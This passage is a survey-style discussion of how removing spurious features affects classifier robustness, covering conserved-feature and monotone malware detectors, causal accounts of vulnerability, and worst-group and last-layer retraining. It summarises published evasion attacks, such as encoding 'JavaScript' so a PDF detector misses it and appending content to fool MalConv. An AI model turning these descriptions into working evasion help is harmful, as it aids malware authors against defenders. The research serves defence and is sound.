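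Each of the four classifiers agreed with people on 48.6% to 51.3% of the pictures designed to make it disagree with another. The average across all four had to be about 50%, because the two classifiers always disagreed and exactly one of them matched each person's choice. The result therefore shows only that none of the four was clearly closer to people than the others. Seventeen other robust classifiers, which played no part in making the pictures, provide a fairer measure. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Reznik and colleagues did not identify which features caused the disagreements, so some may involve spurious cues and others may come from core features that the classifiers weigh differently from people.

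## Whether removing spurious features makes a classifier harder to evade

Adversarial training is designed to resist attacks, and any effect on spurious features is a side effect. Other methods stop a classifier from using features that do not determine the label, which may or may not make it harder to evade. The outcome depends mostly on what the attacker can change. Removing a feature the attacker could have edited eliminates one way to evade the classifier, but if the attacker could not have edited it, the classifier loses evidence that the attack would have left intact.

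### Keeping only what the malware needs

Cylance's fix, which removed the features that were easiest to tamper with, is a simple case of the first kind. Tong, Li and colleagues took the idea much further in *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (2017). They call a feature conserved if an attacker can't change it on its own without breaking the malware. In a malicious PDF, the object that launches a script is conserved. The object that lists the pages is also conserved, because removing it can break the script, but harmless PDFs have one too, so being conserved doesn't make a feature a good sign of malware.

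Tong's group found that only eight of the 6,087 features in SL2013, a PDF detector, were conserved. They tested detectors with EvadeML, an attack that inserts, deletes and swaps objects in a file. EvadeML uses the detector's scores to guide its search and runs each variant in an isolated system to check that it still does harm. The search therefore adapts to each detector, but it was not designed to defeat conserved features. The original SL2013 withstood the attack on 16 of 100 malicious files, while a version that used only the eight conserved features withstood it on all 100.

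Ordinary statistical selection did not reliably find these features. When Tong and colleagues trained a linear detector with a penalty that reduced it to eight features, only three of them were conserved, and the detector was easy to evade. They explain that the strongest correlations often come from attackers' laziness, such as leaving out the author's name, which attackers can easily fix.

The detector with only conserved features was too inaccurate for practical use. When set to wrongly flag 4% of harmless files, it missed 11% of ordinary malware. Other attacks also evaded detectors of this type. One placed a script in a part of the file that the detector did not check. Tong's group designed another specifically to defeat conserved features. It wrote names such as "JavaScript" in a numeric code that the PDF format allows but the detector's feature extractor did not decode, so the malware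 could keep the script it needed without the detector recognizing it. This attack evaded the conserved-feature version of a second detector, PDFRate, every time.

A better approach was to keep all the features and retrain on simulated attacks that did not change the conserved ones. SL2013 then withstood 87% of EvadeML's attacks, compared with 62% after retraining without that restriction. For Hidost, a related detector, the share rose from 70% to 100%. The retrained PDFRate also withstood 98% of the numeric-code attacks. These detectors could still use incidental features, so making a detector much harder to evade does not require removing every spurious feature.

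### Why added content stops helping

A monotone detector's maliciousness score never falls when a feature's value rises. The simplest version is a weighted sum with no negative weights. For example, a hypothetical detector might check whether a program rewrites many files, deletes backups, and contains a printing library. The ordinary version gives these three yes-or-no features weights of 2, 1 and −1.5, while the monotone version uses 2, 1 and 0. Both block any program that scores 1 or more.

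| Program | Ordinary score | Monotone score |
|---|---|---|
| Malware that rewrites files | 2 (blocked) | 2 (blocked) |
| The same malware with a printing library added | 0.5 (allowed) | 2 (blocked) |
| A harmless compression tool that rewrites files and can print | 0.5 (allowed) | 2 (blocked) |

Adding the library no longer helps the attacker, but the monotone detector also blocks the compression tool. The designer could raise the threshold to 2.5 to let the tool through, but then the detector would catch only malware that also deletes backups. The padded malware and the tool have identical features, so no detector limited to these three features could tell them apart.

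Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, built such detectors by resetting any negative weight to zero after each training step. They then tested each detector against an attacker who knew all its parameters but could only add content. The table compares four detectors with their non-negative versions. The accuracy figures are for normal inputs.

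| Detector | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, non-negative | Evasion, ordinary | Evasion, non-negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv, which reads raw bytes | 94.1% | 89.4% | 95.4% | 0.6% |
| Linear model of six-byte sequences | 95.5% | 91.1% | 100% | 0% |
| Spam filter, 2006 messages | 96.5% | 82.6% | 100% | 0% |
| Spam filter, 2007 messages | 99.7% | 93.6% | 100% | 0% |

Adding seven words was enough to get every 2006 spam message past the ordinary filter, and four were enough for the 2007 messages. The only effective remedy Lowd and Meek found for this attack was frequent retraining. Testing an adapted attack is unnecessary to confirm the 0% figure for the three linear detectors, because without negative weights no addition can lower the score.

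The MalConv result is less certain because Fleshman's group did not redesign their attack around the defence. They ran an existing gradient attack against the non-negative network, with access to its new parameters. The 0.6% of files that escaped did so because of a spurious feature. MalConv fills the space after a short file with a special padding value, and the malware in the training data was on average smaller than the harmless software, so the network had learned to treat padding as weak evidence of malware. Appending anything, even random bytes, replaced some of the padding and removed that evidence.

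Other researchers later evaded non-negative MalConv by appending content, according to *Mal2GCN* (2021), which proposes a different non-negative detector. The paper attributes the evasion to the layer that converts each byte into a list of numbers, because that layer prevents the network from being monotone even if all its weights are non-negative.

### Choosing features by the direction an attacker can move them

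Monotonicity protects a detector only if attackers can't lower its features. In *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification* (2018), Incer, Theodorides and colleagues therefore sorted the features of a Windows malware detector by which changes are easy for an attacker to make. They dropped the internet addresses a program contacts, since an attacker can easily change these. They kept library imports and file operations, because adding one is easy while removing one may break the malware. A trusted company's digital signature is easy to strip but hard to obtain, so they recorded its absence as the feature.

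The resulting detector caught 61.9% of malware, compared with 74.6% for an unrestricted one, both at a false-alarm rate of about 1%. Its protection comes from the design, so it holds even against an attacker who knows the whole model. But it covers only the changes that Incer's group judged easy to make, and a clever attacker might find an easy way to remove a feature they had considered safe.

Some of the remaining features are spurious. The detector's decision trees most often used a reputation score, based on how often a program has run on other people's computers, and whether the program was packed. Neither makes a program malicious. The detector can still use packing because malware authors who stopped packing their files would expose their code. The method therefore removes features an attacker can use to look harmless, whether or not they are spurious.

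Incer and colleagues also tried blocking a program if either the monotone or the ordinary detector flagged it. One such combination caught 73% of malware at a 1% false-alarm rate. The monotone detector caught 56% by itself, and attackers could still try to evade detection for the malware that only the ordinary detector caught.

A monotone model can be easier to evade than an unrestricted one if an attacker who can only add content can still lower its features. Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, tested this with a standard feature set that includes the share of each byte value in a file, which falls when other bytes are added. A monotone network withstood attacks on 71.5% of files, compared with 82.0% for an unrestricted network.

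When Gimenez's group dropped every feature whose value any of their example attacks had lowered, three kinds of model withstood all attacks on the test files. One was an ordinary random forest, which averages many decision trees and has no monotonicity constraint, so removing the fragile features was enough in this test. The forest's chance of ranking a random malicious file above a random harmless one fell only from 96.2% to 95.2%. But the test used eight ready-made attacks that had no access to the models' parameters, had a limit of 60 seconds each, and were not adapted to the defence. The perfect score is therefore much weaker evidence than a proof.

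Gimenez and colleagues also prove that any robust detector can be rewritten as a monotone one by transforming its features. The proof orders programs by the detector's own scores, so it doesn't show how to find the transformation in advance. In practice, they learn one from example attacks. If an attacker can swap one file-opening command for another, the total count of the two commands stays the same, so a monotone detector can safely use that total. Their network with a learned transformation withstood attacks on 96.0% of files.

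### Reducing the cost, and the attacks that remain

Much of the accuracy cost comes from how the detector combines its evidence. Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, describe an Android detector that reads each feature of an app as a piece of text, such as the name of a permission, and converts it into a list of numbers. For each position in the list, the detector keeps only the highest value found anywhere in the app:

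rⱼ(S) = max φⱼ(s), over all features s in the app S

The malicious score is a weighted sum of the highest value at each position, with no negative weights. Adding harmless features can't lower a maximum. For example, if the highest value at some position is 0.7, an addition with a value of 0.1 leaves it at 0.7. Only the final weights therefore need a constraint, and the network can learn how to interpret each feature without one. An older network adds up the features' contributions instead. Making its last layer non-negative was not enough, because negative contributions in earlier layers could still cancel the malicious ones, and the strongest attack evaded detection for essentially all the malware.

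Herzog and colleagues measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of malware caught. Their detector scored 48.1% without the constraint and 38.4% with it. Making every weight in the older network non-negative reduced its score from 37.5% to 13.1%.

Herzog's group tested five attacks, each of which could add up to 100 pieces of code from harmless apps. The strongest was the code-copying attack of Pierazzi and colleagues, which had full access to the model. Herzog's group adapted it to the new design so that it computed exactly how each addition would change the score. The attack succeeded on 96.5% of the malware that the unconstrained version had detected, but it never succeeded against the constrained version.

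Retraining narrows the gap between the two versions. When analysts labelled 400 apps a month and the detector was retrained on them, including ones the attacker had modified, the unconstrained version had an F1 score of 36.7% under attack and the constrained version 38.4%. When the attacker kept changing each app until the detector was confident it was harmless, so that analysts were unlikely to see it, the unconstrained version's score was 30.3% and the constrained version's was still 38.4%.

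If a harmless app contains all the features of a piece of malware, a monotone detector must score the app at least as high as the malware, so it cannot flag the malware without also flagging the app. This conflict affected 32% of the malware when the detector used the usual list of 10,000 features, but only 3% when it could use every feature, including ones that first appeared after training. Richer features can therefore recover some of the accuracy lost to monotonicity.

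None of these guarantees stops an attacker from removing or disguising malicious features, as Microsoft points out in its explanation of monotonic models. One example is Lucas and colleagues' method of rewriting code in place without changing what it does. Herzog's group treats such attacks as out of scope. Examining the program while it runs may help. *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* applies the same constraint to logs of a program's behaviour, so that extra harmless activity can't lower the score.

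Non-negative weights are much less useful for images, because an attacker can darken a pixel as easily as brighten it. Fleshman's group found that they gave some protection against one multi-step attack designed to produce a confident wrong answer, but reported that stronger attacks, including PGD, defeat the image version of the defense.

### The causal account

The malware methods start from what an attacker can do. Some researchers start instead from why the spurious correlation exists, and argue that it causes adversarial vulnerability in general. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) describes text classification with a causal graph, in which arrows run from causes to effects:

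X ← N → Y

X is the text, Y is the label, and N stands for factors, such as style, that influence both without changing the text's content. A classifier can infer the style from the text and use it to predict the label. This helps as long as the relationship between style and label holds, but an attacker who can change the style can mislead the classifier.

Suppose positive and negative reviews are equally common, 80% of positive reviews are informal, 80% of negative ones are formal, and style and content are independent within each class. A formal style then multiplies the odds that a review is negative by 4, and an informal style divides them by 4. If the content of a formal review makes it three times as likely to be negative as positive, a classifier that uses both style and content gives odds of 12 to 1 for negative. An attacker who makes the review informal without changing its content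 reduces those odds to 3 to 4, so the classifier labels it positive. A classifier that uses only content would still give odds of 3 to 1 and label it negative.

*Causal Information Bottleneck Boosts Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Network* (2022) uses the same graph for images, with backgrounds, colours and camera angles as examples of style. *CausalAdv* (2021) extends the approach to how adversarial examples are generated, and concludes that the spurious correlation between style and label is important for explaining and reducing vulnerability. It proposes adversarial distribution alignment, a training method that accounts for this correlation, and notes that the method has much in common with existing forms of adversarial training.

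That similarity makes the causal claim hard to test with robust accuracy alone. If such a method makes a classifier more robust, the gain could come from training on attacked inputs rather than from weakening the link between style and label. A better test would compare the method with ordinary adversarial training at the same budget and measure how much each classifier relies on style. The text method has a similar problem because it connects its causal objective to randomised smoothing, which classifies many randomly altered copies of an input and takes the most common answer. A smoothing guarantee covers every attack within its stated limits, including adapted ones, but it depends on how stable the votes are, so it would hold even if the causal explanation were wrong.

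Moayeri and colleagues present the main evidence against the claim that removing spurious features generally makes a classifier harder to evade. They found that adversarial training often made networks rely more on backgrounds, especially under ℓ2 budgets. If adversarial vulnerability came from reliance on spurious features, reducing the vulnerability should have reduced that reliance. In their experiments on coloured CIFAR-10 images, a stronger spurious correlation between tint and class also raised accuracy under attack.

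Moayeri's group acknowledges that the spurious features it studied may differ from those in the causal accounts. After adversarial training, a network could rely less on faint style cues and more on visible backgrounds. Style could therefore still be one cause of vulnerability, but the evidence contradicts the idea that spurious features always make a classifier easier to attack. Nakkiran's non-transferable examples are also hard to fit into the causal graph because they use no feature that predicts the label.

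### Training for the worst group and retraining the last layer

A third family of methods tries to make classifiers accurate on the examples that break a spurious correlation. Group distributionally robust optimisation, the method that Sagawa and colleagues tested on Waterbirds, replaces the average loss with the loss of the worst group:

minimise over θ the highest average loss in any group g

In Waterbirds, the groups are the four combinations of bird type and background. The 56 waterbirds on land matter as much as the thousands of birds on their usual backgrounds, because training concentrates on whichever group the classifier performs worst on.

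Someone has to label the groups first. In *Robustness to Spurious Correlations via Human Annotations*, Srivastava, Hashimoto and Liang (2020) asked people to suggest an unmeasured factor that might explain each example, such as smoking for an underweight patient with heart disease. Using these suggestions to define the possible shifts improved results by 5–10% on a digit task where rotation was the misleading factor, and by 1.5–5% on police-stop records from New York. These tests measured performance when correlations changed, with no attacker choosing the inputs.

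Last-layer retraining takes less computation. The designer freezes the network's internal layers and replaces the final weights with new ones fitted on data where the spurious correlation is absent or weak. This works if the network has already learned the core features but gives them too little weight.

Such retraining can help against one attack and hurt against another. In a hypothetical example, the last layer receives a measurement of the bird, 0.8, and one of the background, 1, and a positive total means "waterbird". The original layer adds the two, while the retrained one doubles the bird measurement and ignores the background. If an attacker replaces the background, its measurement changes to −1. The original layer's total then falls from 1.8 to −0.2, so the attack succeeds, while the retrained layer's total stays at 1.6. Small pixel changes can lower the bird measurement by 0.9 but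 the background measurement by only 0.1. They succeed only against the retrained layer, whose total falls to −0.2, because the original layer's total is still 0.8.

| Last layer | No attack | Background replaced | Small pixel changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird and background | 1.8 | −0.2 | 0.8 |
| Bird only | 1.6 | 1.6 | −0.2 |

Removing the background as a feature protects the classifier from an attacker who can replace the background. It also makes the classifier easier to fool with small pixel changes, because the background was more stable under those changes than the remaining features.

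Moayeri's experiment with tinted images supports the second part of this example. The small-change attack left most of the tint in place, so while the correlation held, networks that had not learned to use the tint were less accurate under attack than networks that had. These networks had no defence that the attack needed to adapt to.

Worst-group accuracy is a rough estimate of a classifier's accuracy against an attacker who can choose the background. This attacker would produce images like those in the worst group, such as a waterbird on a typical land background. But the attacker can also search for an unusually misleading background, as Xiao and colleagues did, so accuracy under attack may be lower than worst-group accuracy.

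Retraining only the last layer also leaves the internal measurements as fragile as before. An attacker can move the new score by at most the length of the new weight vector times the largest change they can cause in those measurements. Moayeri's group relied on this in its Waterbirds experiment, where it froze the internal layers to keep the networks robust, but the experiment did not test whether the new classifiers withstand attacks.

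Training settings can have a similar effect without group labels. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) found that larger training steps made several kinds of network rely less on spurious features. They attribute this to confident mistakes. Suppose a network relies on a spurious feature that is wrong in 2.5% of examples, and it always favours the class associated with that feature by 2 points. The exceptions account for about 30% of the total loss. If large steps raise the margin to 6 points, the exceptions account for about 98% of the loss, and training pushes the network strongly towards the core feature.

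The same growth in scores could mask the gradient and make such a network look harder to attack than it is. A test should therefore include an attack that overconfidence can't weaken, such as the targeted PGD in AutoAttack.
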